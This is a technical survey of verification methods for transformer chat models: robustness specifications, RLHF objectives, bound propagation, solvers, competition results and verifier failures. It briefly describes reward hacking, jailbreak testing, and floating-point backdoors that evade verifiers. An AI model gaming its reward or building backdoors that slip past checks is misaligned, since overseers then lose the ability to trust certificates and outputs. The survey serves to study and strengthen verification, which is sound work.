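# Robustness and verification methods for transformer language models trained with human feedback

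## What would it mean to verify a chat model?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Researchers developed most of its methods on image classifiers and small networks that control machines. A chat model, by contrast, is a very large network that writes text, tuned by its developer on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers must decide what to prove about a chat model before they can apply these methods to it.

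*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) uses the engineering distinction between verification, which checks a system against its design specifications, and validation, which checks that it meets its users' needs. A specification here is the exact claim to be proved, namely that the outputs have a certain property for every input in a certain set. Image classifiers have a standard specification, but chat models have no agreed counterpart, which causes much of the difficulty in verifying them.

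### Tests and proofs

A neural network is a function. An image classifier takes a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel) and returns one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. It computes the scores through layers of arithmetic, most of which multiply their input by a table of learned numbers, called weights, and then apply a simple nonlinear function. Anyone who has the weights can carry out every step, but there are millions of weights, so nobody can tell just by reading them how the scores will respond when the input changes.

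An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network's prediction becomes wrong, although a person would see no difference that matters. For example, a classifier might take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and give class A the score 3x₁ and class B the score 2x₂. On the input (1, 1), class A wins by 3 to 2. If an adversary can change each number by up to 0.21, most changes leave A ahead, but at (0.79, 1.21) A scores 2.37 and B scores 2.42, so the prediction changes to B.

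Testing this classifier on random inputs from the allowed range would probably miss the problem. The failing inputs fill one corner, about 1/850 of the square, so a hundred random tests will all pass about 89% of the time. A proof covers every input in the square. Class A's lead is 3x₁ − 2x₂, which shrinks fastest when x₁ falls and x₂ rises. If each number can change by up to ε, the smallest possible lead is 1 − 5ε. The prediction is therefore safe for every ε below 0.2 and needs no further testing in that range.

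Developers mostly publish evidence from tests about the safety of chat models. Many of these tests look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from the same month, describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and adding new rounds of automated attacks. Such tests find real faults, but a test that finds none doesn't rule out faults that a better test would find.

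Tests can support a weaker guarantee. Say a tester draws 299 prompts independently from some distribution and the model passes on all of them. If the true failure rate were 1 percent or more, the probability of this result would be below 5 percent, since 0.99 to the power 299 is about 0.0495. The tester can then state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate on that distribution is below 1 percent. This is a statistical certificate, whereas the argument about the square gave a deterministic one. It does not bound the failure rate under attack, because an attacker does not draw prompts at random from that distribution.

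### The local robustness property

The claim about the toy classifier is an instance of the local robustness property. Write s(x, k) for the score of class k on input x, and let y be the correct class of one particular input x. The classifier is locally robust at x with radius ε if

s(x′, y) > s(x′, k) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and every other class k.

In words, the correct class keeps the highest score for every input x′ within distance ε of x. These inputs form the perturbation set. The property is local because it covers only inputs near x, so a network that is robust around one photograph may fail around another. It also depends on the distance measure. In the toy case, limiting the change in each number separately gives a safe radius of 0.2, while limiting the straight-line distance gives 1/√13, or about 0.277.

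In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pose the same question as finding the smallest value of s(x′, y) − s(x′, k) over the perturbation set and checking whether it is positive. Other weighted sums of outputs, taken over other input sets, can express requirements besides robustness, and Shi and colleagues cite earlier work on invariance to rotation and on conservation of energy.

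The exact minimum took one line to calculate for the toy classifier because the scores were linear. For a network with even the simplest common nonlinearity, max(0, z), the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Many verifiers therefore compute a lower bound instead, a number guaranteed to lie at or below the true minimum. If the bound is positive, so is the minimum, and the property holds.

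A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample for every property it is given. Suppose a verifier for the toy classifier uses the cruder bound 1 − 6ε. At ε = 0.15 the bound is 0.1, so the verifier proves the property. At ε = 0.18 the bound is −0.08, so the verifier returns no proof, although the true minimum is 0.1 and the property holds. This verifier is sound but incomplete. An incomplete verifier leaves some true properties unproved, but a proof from an unsound verifier doesn't guarantee that the property holds.

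### How a transformer produces an answer

Chat models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A fixed procedure first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a set vocabulary. The network represents each token by an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, together with some signal of the token's position. All later arithmetic is on vectors.

The operation that sets transformers apart is attention, which mixes information between positions. At each position the network multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values likewise in K and V, the output is

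softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax exponentiates each entry and divides by the total of its row, so that every row becomes a set of positive weights adding up to one. Multiplying by V then gives each position a weighted average of the values.

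In a text of two tokens, the second token's query might give scaled scores of 0 with the first key and 1.10 with the second. The exponentials are 1 and about 3, so the weights are about 0.25 and 0.75. If the values are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the output for the second token is about (1, 3). Changing the first token would change both its value and its key, and the new key would change the weights. In chat models, each position usually draws only on itself and earlier positions.

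After attention, an ordinary feed-forward layer processes each position separately. The network repeats these two steps many times, with several attention operations running in parallel each time. Some deployed models also route each token to a subset of the parameters, as in the "mixture-of-experts" transformer that Google DeepMind describes in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5. This further complicates verification, because a small change in a vector can switch which weights apply.

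At the last position the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is the next-token distribution. A program draws one token from it, appends the token to the text and runs the network again, until a token comes up that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer y = (y₁, y₂, y₃, …) to a prompt x is then a product:

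π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

An answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Researchers who tune such models call the distribution over answers the policy, written π.

### Tuning on human preferences

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text. OpenAI and Anthropic each report using more than ten trillion tokens for recent models. Developers then tune the model further to make it a useful assistant, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps.

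The developer begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. Next comes a reward model. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and the developer trains a separate network r(x, y) to give the preferred answer, y⁺, a higher score than the rejected one, y⁻. The training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

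L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ], with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

E is the average over all the comparisons, and σ turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Because the loss depends only on the difference, adding 10 to the reward of every answer would leave it unchanged, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself.

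In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model π₀, commonly the fine-tuned model from the first step. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when they agree. Ono and colleagues explain the penalty by the limits of the reward model, which is reliable only near the kind of answers in its training data; a policy that drifts away can collect high rewards for poor answers, a failure known as reward hacking.

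Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one half, and the penalty weight β is 0.5. Keeping the reference probabilities scores 0.5. Moving all probability to the good answer gives the full reward minus a penalty of 0.35, for a total of 0.65. The best policy lies between the two, with about 88 percent on the good answer and a total of 0.72. A smaller β increases that share, but for any β above zero the best policy still gives the bad answer some probability, so the RLHF objective makes unwanted answers rarer without ruling them out.

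Developers now train chat models on human preferences together with other kinds of data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. Google's corresponding summary for Gemma 4 lists human-preference data alongside data for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the aim of this later training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written "constitution", though crowd workers still supply preference choices, safety evaluations and adversarial tests. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may use AI models to generate training examples for instruction following, reasoning and safety, and experienced professionals create data for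 it that represent real knowledge work.

### Where the classical property stops fitting

The local robustness property assumes that inputs can change by small amounts, that each input has one correct output class, and that a person has already labeled that class. All three assumptions fit chat models poorly.

Small input changes are harder to define for text than for images. A pixel can become one percent brighter, but no word lies one percent of the way from "good" to "great". Shi and colleagues, who worked on text classifiers, perturb the embeddings instead. At chosen positions in a sentence, each word's vector may shift anywhere within distance ε, while all other positions stay fixed. The resulting certificate is a theorem about the network, but almost all the vectors it covers belong to no word, so an attacker who can only type words could not produce them. The certificate may also leave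 out a good synonym, and it never covers a sentence with a word added or removed.

One can instead define the perturbation set by listing permitted substitutions, but the number of versions grows fast. A 20-word prompt with five substitutes for each word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A small edit can also change the meaning substantially. Slightly brightening a picture of a cat does not change its correct label, but inserting "not" into a request can reverse the correct answer. Someone therefore has to judge which edits should leave the answer unchanged, because a distance formula cannot determine this.

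The outputs are a worse fit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, many of them acceptable, and the same prompt can produce a different one each time. "The correct class keeps the highest score" could still apply to a single next-token distribution, but guarantees about single tokens do not add up to much over a long answer. If the chance of going wrong is one in 10,000 at each token, it is about 9.5 percent over a thousand tokens. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and a certificate for that setting would then cover that setting only. With sampling left on, the natural claim is about total probability:

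for every prompt x in the set S, an answer drawn from π(· | x) fails the requirement with probability at most τ.

The remaining term is "the requirement". For an image, the correct label comes with the data. For a chat model, the developer has preference comparisons, a reward model fitted to them, and perhaps a constitution written in prose, but none of these defines an acceptable answer in a way a proof could use. The reward model comes closest because it is a function, but its scores have no fixed zero and it copies human judgement imperfectly. A proof therefore needs an oracle, a fixed procedure that decides whether an answer satisfies the property. Some requirements have a good oracle, such as that code passes a set of tests or that an answer contains no string from a forbidden list. For "harmless" or "honest", the oracle will usually be another trained network or a human rater. The certificate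 is then only as reliable as that judge, and checking whether the judge is right is a matter of validation rather than verification.

Huang and colleagues made an early attempt to fit language models into this scheme. They treat the model as a function M from texts to texts, define a second function H that returns the response a human would give, and use an oracle to check whether M(x) and H(x) are similar enough. They add a method for generating test cases and a measure of how many of the relevant cases the tests cover. Verification then means checking whether the share of tests that pass is above a threshold.

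This is a much weaker requirement than one that must hold "for every x′". A pass rate describes only the cases somebody tried, and it becomes a statistical certificate only when those cases are a random sample from a stated distribution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sampling methods can carry probabilistic guarantees, while the link between coverage measures and such guarantees was still under investigation. H is also hard to obtain, since nobody can ask a person about every prompt. They accepted the weaker requirement because they judged that methods which work through a network's weights would do poorly in practice at this scale, and that the existing alternatives for language, which only query the model, did not scale to large models either. They also cited the lack of any natural ordering between texts and the randomness of the outputs.

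The model behind a chat product also changes over time, which complicates verification. Huang and colleagues cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found that their behaviour had shifted noticeably in three months. A proof about one set of weights does not carry over to the next. A company may also surround the model with safeguards such as guardrail classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts or answers for harmful content. Anthropic specifies in its Sonnet 5 system card that, unless it notes otherwise, its evaluations concern the final snapshot of the model with safeguards included. A certificate has to be at least as specific about the snapshot and safeguards it covers, because a guarantee for the model alone is a different claim from a guarantee for the model with its safeguards.

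## How do verifiers prove things about classical networks?

The first neural network verifiers handled networks built from weighted sums and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Weighted sums are easy to reason about, but a ReLU is harder because it follows one linear rule for negative inputs (the output is 0) and another for positive inputs (the output is z). A network with a thousand ReLUs is therefore made up of many linear pieces, and a verifier has to rule out a violation on every piece that overlaps the perturbation set, preferably without checking them one by one.

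One very small network is enough to show the main methods. Its input x can lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and its output is

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

Suppose the specification is that y stays below 1.5. When x is negative, the second ReLU gives 0 and y = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. When x is positive, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1] and the specification holds. A verifier has to prove this automatically.

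### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then adds the products. To get the upper limit, it swaps the two limits. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both limits.

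In the example, x + 1 lies in [0, 2], and the first ReLU leaves that range unchanged. The second ReLU turns [−1, 1] into [0, 1]. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2. The resulting range, [−1, 2], is sound because it contains the true range, but it is three times as wide and doesn't prove that y stays below 1.5.

An output of 2 is impossible because ReLU(x + 1) = 2 only when x = 1, while ReLU(x) = 0 only when x is zero or negative. Interval arithmetic does not account for both terms depending on the same x. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this the dependency problem and note that it can make the output interval far too large for complex functions. In a deep network, later layers start from intervals that are already too wide.

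### Linear relaxation

A better method carries formulas in x through the network instead of bare numbers. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, there are three possibilities. When l is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing. When u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. In both cases the verifier can replace it exactly. When l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is "unstable", and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

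αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and the verifier can choose its slope.

In the example, only the second ReLU is unstable. With l = −1 and u = 1, the enclosure is αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. To bound y from above, the verifier subtracts the lower line:

y ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x ≤ 2 − α.

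With α = 0 the upper bound is 2, no better than the interval bound. With α = 1 it is 1, which is exact, and any α above 0.5 is enough to prove the specification. Subtracting the upper line instead gives y ≥ (x + 1)/2, which is at least 0, so the lower bound is also exact.

CROWN, a method from 2018, computes bounds for deep networks by working backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron with its linear bounds in terms of the previous layer and repeats this until only the inputs remain. It then inserts the limits on the inputs. Every unstable ReLU has its own slope α, and the best choice depends on the property being verified. A later version, α-CROWN, improves these slopes step by step using gradients. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is still valid if the search stops early, though it may be looser.

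### Splitting into cases

When a bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately, a method called branch and bound. Splitting the example at x = 0 tightens the bound. On the left half, ReLU(x) is 0, so y = x + 1, which is at most 1. On the right half, ReLU(x) is x, so y is exactly 1.

Plain interval bounds also get tighter on smaller pieces. On a piece of width w in the right half, they give an upper bound of 1 + w, so cutting that half into three pieces is enough to prove that y stays below 1.5. Splitting the input range works well for networks with few inputs. An image has thousands, so verifiers for image networks usually split on an unstable ReLU instead, assuming its input is negative in one branch and positive in the other.

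Such an assumption about a neuron deep in the network doesn't translate into a simple range for each input, so β-CROWN adds it to the bound with a multiplier, β. For example, if the verifier still lets x range over [−1, 1] in the branch where x ≤ 0, the formula y = x + 1 allows y to reach 2. But −x cannot be negative in this branch, so y ≤ x + 1 + β(−x) for every β ≥ 0, and setting β = 1 lowers the bound to 1.

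Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy to solve. Branch and bound on ReLUs is therefore complete in principle, but n unstable ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, more than a quadrillion when n is 50. The method is practical only when good bounds settle most branches early.

Verifiers sometimes fail to prove a property even when a person can see at once that it holds. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built image networks from many pairs of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b larger than c. The worked example is one such pair, with b = 1 and c = 0. Both terms share the same s, so no pair can be negative, which makes the networks robust by construction. Five leading verifiers were given 46 such tasks, with ten minutes for each. The best proved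 36 and the weakest 31. A relaxation that treats the two ReLUs of a pair separately makes a small error on each pair, and the errors add up.

### Exact solvers

Some complete verifiers translate the whole problem into constraints for a solver. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The user asks it to find a violation, here an x in [−1, 1] for which y is at least 1.5. If none exists, the specification holds.

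Reluplex first treats the output of each ReLU as a separate variable. If r is the output of the second ReLU, the values x = 1 and r = 0 give y = 2 and satisfy all the linear constraints, but r should be 1. Reluplex tries to repair such mismatches with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. In the example, both cases lead to a contradiction, which proves the specification.

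Mixed-integer programming instead represents the state of the ReLU by a variable b that must be 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ x, r ≤ b, r ≤ x + 1 − b.

Setting b = 0 forces r = 0 and allows only x ≤ 0. Setting b = 1 forces r = x and allows only x ≥ 0. A solver that maximises x + 1 − r under these constraints finds the exact answer, 1. It usually starts by letting b take fractional values, which already gives 1 here because r ≥ 0 and r ≥ x both apply, whereas the linear relaxation could use only one lower line. If the fractional answer isn't tight enough, the solver branches. Troxell and colleagues use the same encoding to calculate the exact radius at which a small network's prediction first changes.

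### What the tools can settle in 2026

The research groups compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the most recent results. The organisers ran thirteen tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 benchmarks. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150 points, and running out of time scores zero. The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so the maximum total is 2,400.

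| Tool | Score | Tasks settled | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, runs linear bound propagation on a graphics processor, with adjustable slopes and branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN had also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

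Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly running the Opus 4.8 model. It combines most of the techniques above, including α-CROWN-style slopes, mixed-integer programming and its own branch and bound. The AI-written tool came within 3 percent of the score of a system based on eight years of research papers. It also returned no incorrect results, though that doesn't prove it sound.

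Verification has become faster on the oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu. Its 45 small networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and each has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 tasks on it, which range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Most of the other networks are much smaller. In about two-thirds of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, no network has more than two million parameters, and one network has only 275.

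However, parameter count predicts difficulty poorly. Another benchmark includes networks with only two inputs but up to 67 million parameters, and five tools solved every task in it. The best tools can fail on much smaller networks if the perturbation set leaves many ReLUs unstable.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University measured how often this happens on image classifiers. He used alpha-beta-CROWN to check the local robustness of six networks trained to be certifiably robust, with 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (about 5 percent) timed out, and these used nearly 35 days of computing time.

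Timeout rates varied widely between networks. Fewer than 5 percent of tasks timed out on four of the networks, but 14.3 percent did on the worst. That network classifies small photographs, and the specification lets every colour value change by up to 2 steps out of 255. The verifier proved robustness for 60.3 percent of the images. The true figure could be as high as 74.6 percent, because the images left unresolved even with a thousand seconds each might all be robust.

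### How verifiers go wrong

Verifiers are often complicated programs, and eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one result counted as incorrect. Agate, an early prototype, had the most, with 955. These include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, and Agate's developer attributes some of them to a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results, 86 came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers.

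SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports the property as proved if the range it has found contains no violation. This method can miss violations, and its developer describes the verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox still scored full marks on two benchmarks, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence of soundness.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools give different results, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample. If it can't, the organisers accept the other tool's result that the property holds. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed whenever the violation is hard to find. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported a perfect result on a benchmark of vision transformers, but the organisers later found the result unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

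In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) set out to catch such errors by training 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points but resist attack everywhere else nearby. They kept only the points that strong automated attacks had failed to find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof of robustness for a region containing one of these counterexamples must have a fault.

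Alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, all well-known tools, failed this test on some of the networks. The first two had the same bug because both used a library that assumed an average-pooling layer's window size and step size were always equal, and that silently computed wrong bounds when they weren't. The library's developers have since fixed it, but agreement between two verifiers is still weak evidence if both rely on the same code.

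Troxell and colleagues later found a different fault by testing networks whose exact robustness radius they had calculated. One popular verifier mishandled specifications with several alternative conditions and labeled non-robust networks as robust, a bug its developers have also corrected. Some tools made the opposite mistake, reporting violations that didn't exist when the perturbation radius was 99.9 percent of the exact limit.

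Errors near the boundary often come from rounding. The proofs described above treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited digits and round after every operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In standard double precision, under a common rounding rule, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

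The competition changed its rules in 2026 for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance, so "proved" and "violated" could both count as correct for the same task. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If the output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001 when the organisers run the network, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise a rival that claims a proof.

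An attacker can make this gap far larger than rounding normally would. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that ignoring rounding error makes verification unsound, and gave an efficient way to find inputs that refute a verifier's claims. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine that runs them. One of their digit classifiers was 98.11 percent accurate at one level of numerical precision and 0.11 percent accurate at another. None of the verifiers they tested caught all of these backdoors. Even tools that account for their own rounding errors missed some, because they bound the ideal network rather than the one in use.

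This attack requires control over the weights, and an honest developer's network is unlikely to reverse its answers this way. But the attack shows that a certificate may not cover the deployed model. To extend the proof to that model, a verifier would have to know the precision, rounding rules and order of operations on the machine that runs it.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the network's mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 such programs, from single operations to whole networks, with known correct answers. General software verifiers reached no conclusion on most of them and gave wrong verdicts about 3 percent of the time, so they cannot yet replace verifiers that analyze the mathematical function.

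### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier claims that none exists, users have to trust it unless it also supplies a proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a way for verifiers to produce such proofs. Each proof is a tree in which every fork splits a ReLU into its two cases, and every leaf lists multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction.

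In the worked example, the tree has one fork and two end points. The proof assumes that y ≥ 1.5 and derives a contradiction in each case. If x ≤ 0, then y = x + 1, so x + 1 ≥ 1.5. Adding −x ≥ 0 gives 1 ≥ 1.5, which is false. If x ≥ 0, then y = 1, and the assumption again becomes 1 ≥ 1.5. A checker only has to go through the tree, add up constraints and compare numbers. It doesn't need to repeat the search for good splits, which accounts for most of a verifier's complexity. If rounding has led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at one of the end points and the user receives a warning.

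Proof trees can become very large because a hard problem may need a huge number of cases. Verifiers shorten them with lemmas that use the limits on one variable to tighten the limits on another, sometimes before any split. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies ways to shrink the resulting proofs.

The checker must also be correct. Marabou's checker uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, so it can make the same kind of error it is supposed to catch. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues addressed this by rewriting the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, which let them prove properties of the checker itself.

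*TorchLean* (2026) also defines the network in Lean, a proof assistant for machine-checked mathematics, and uses that single definition both to run the model and to compute interval and CROWN-style bounds. Sharing the definition removes the risk that the verifier and the running program interpret the same model file differently. A checker in Lean then recomputes each step and accepts a certificate only if the bounds match.

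VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs of this kind, though Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal. The competition accepts a tool's report that a property holds unless another tool finds a counterexample.

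## How are bounds computed through attention, and how large a transformer can they handle?

In a classical network the weights are constants, so a weighted sum adds no error to a verifier's linear bounds, and all the looseness comes from the ReLUs. Attention is harder to bound because a transformer calculates its attention weights from its input text. When the input can vary, the weights vary too, and the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain quantities.

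Every attention operation contains two such products, queries times keys and attention weights times values, with a softmax in between. Uncertainty also spreads between positions. If an attacker alters one word, only that word's vector is uncertain at first, but after the first attention layer, so is the vector at every position that attends to it.

### Planes around a product

Suppose one coordinate of a query, q, lies in [1, 3] and the matching coordinate of a key, k, lies in [−1, 2]. The product qk reaches its extreme values when q and k are both at endpoints of their ranges. The products there are −1, 2, −3 and 6, so the interval bound is [−3, 6]. This bound is exact, but it discards how qk depends on q and k, so terms that share those variables can't cancel in later layers. Linear relaxation keeps that dependence by bounding qk above and below with linear formulas in q and k.

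Inside the rectangle, q − 1 and 2 − k are never negative, so their product isn't either. This gives an upper plane:

(q − 1)(2 − k) ≥ 0, which rearranges to qk ≤ 2q + k − 2.

The other two sides of the rectangle give a second one:

(3 − q)(k + 1) ≥ 0, which rearranges to qk ≤ −q + 3k + 3.

Pairing the sides differently gives two lower planes, qk ≥ −q + k + 1 and qk ≥ 2q + 3k − 6.

At the midpoint, where q = 2 and k = 0.5, the true product is 1. Both upper planes give 2.5 there, and both lower planes give −0.5. The error of 1.5 is half the width of q's range times half the width of k's range (1 × 1.5). The same rule holds for any rectangle, so halving both ranges cuts the error to a quarter.

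The two upper planes differ away from the midpoint. The first is exact along the sides q = 1 and k = 2 but gives 3 at the corner (3, −1), where the true product is −3. The second is exact at that corner but 6 too high at the opposite corner. Each is 1.5 too high on average over the rectangle. Shi and colleagues, who built the first verifier for transformers, proved that no valid upper plane has a smaller average error. Because the two planes tied, Shi and colleagues used the first one everywhere.

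A score is a sum of many such products, and their errors add up. If the query and key have 64 coordinates, each uncertain by ±0.1, the midpoint error is 0.01 per product and 0.64 for the sum, or 0.08 after dividing by √64. If each coordinate is uncertain by ±0.5, the error in the score is 2. The softmax exponentiates the score, so an error of 0.08 changes the exponential by about 8 percent, while an error of 2 multiplies it by 7.4.

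### Bounding the softmax

In an earlier example, scores of 0 and 1.10 gave two tokens attention weights of about 0.25 and 0.75. If each score can move by 0.5 in either direction, the true range of the second weight is 0.52 to 0.89. Applying interval arithmetic to the formula e^s₂ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂) gives a range of 0.28 to 2.04, although no weight can exceed 1. This is the dependency problem again, because e^s₂ appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

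Dividing the top and bottom of this weight's formula by e^s₂ turns it into 1 / (1 + e^(s₁ − s₂)), and interval arithmetic on this version gives the exact range. But bounding each weight separately still ignores that the weights add up to 1. If the two tokens have values 10 and 11, the output is a weighted average that must lie between 10.52 and 10.89, but separate ranges for the two weights allow anything from 6.9 to 14.6.

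To bound the softmax, the verifier of Shi and colleagues bounds each exponential by straight lines, adds these bounds, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplies each exponential by that reciprocal using the planes described above. The lower line for each exponential is a tangent. The tangent to eˢ at a point d falls to zero at s = d − 1, and if that happens within the range of the score, the lower bound on the sum could reach zero, leaving the reciprocal with no upper bound. The verifier therefore places the tangent point less than 1 above the lowest possible score, which keeps the line positive but makes it looser when the range is wide.

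In 2023 Dennis Wei and colleagues published convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds for the softmax as a whole, which suit standard optimisation methods. If the values are fixed and each score has its own range, the extreme outputs can be calculated exactly. Raising a token's score pulls the weighted average towards that token's value, so the average is largest when the scores of tokens with high values are at the top of their ranges and the other scores are at the bottom of theirs. Sorting n tokens by value leaves fewer than n combinations to try. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) bases transformer verification on exact optimisation of the softmax. In an attention layer, however, the values are also uncertain and the scores depend on each other because they come from the same text, so an exact answer for the softmax does not give an exact answer for the layer.

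### From one layer to a whole network

CROWN's backward method needs a lot of memory in a transformer because every position depends on every other position, so the verifier has to store a separate matrix for each pair. Shi and colleagues avoid this by going forwards through the attention layers and backwards through everything else. In the forward steps, they express each value as a linear function of the altered words only.

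They tested this on small sentiment classifiers for Yelp reviews. For each sentence, they computed a certified radius, the largest perturbation for which the verifier still finds a proof. They measured distance as the sum of all the changes to a word's vector. The purely backward method certified an average radius of 3.74 in 141 seconds, the combined method 3.73 in 24 seconds, and the purely forward method 2.17 in 13 seconds.

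Depth is a bigger problem because later layers start from wider ranges, and the error in bounding each product grows with the product of the ranges' widths. The table gives average radii, in straight-line distance, for Yelp classifiers of one to three layers when one word's vector can move. For comparison, the researchers searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the classifier's answer when it replaces the original.

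| Layers | Certified with interval bounds | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

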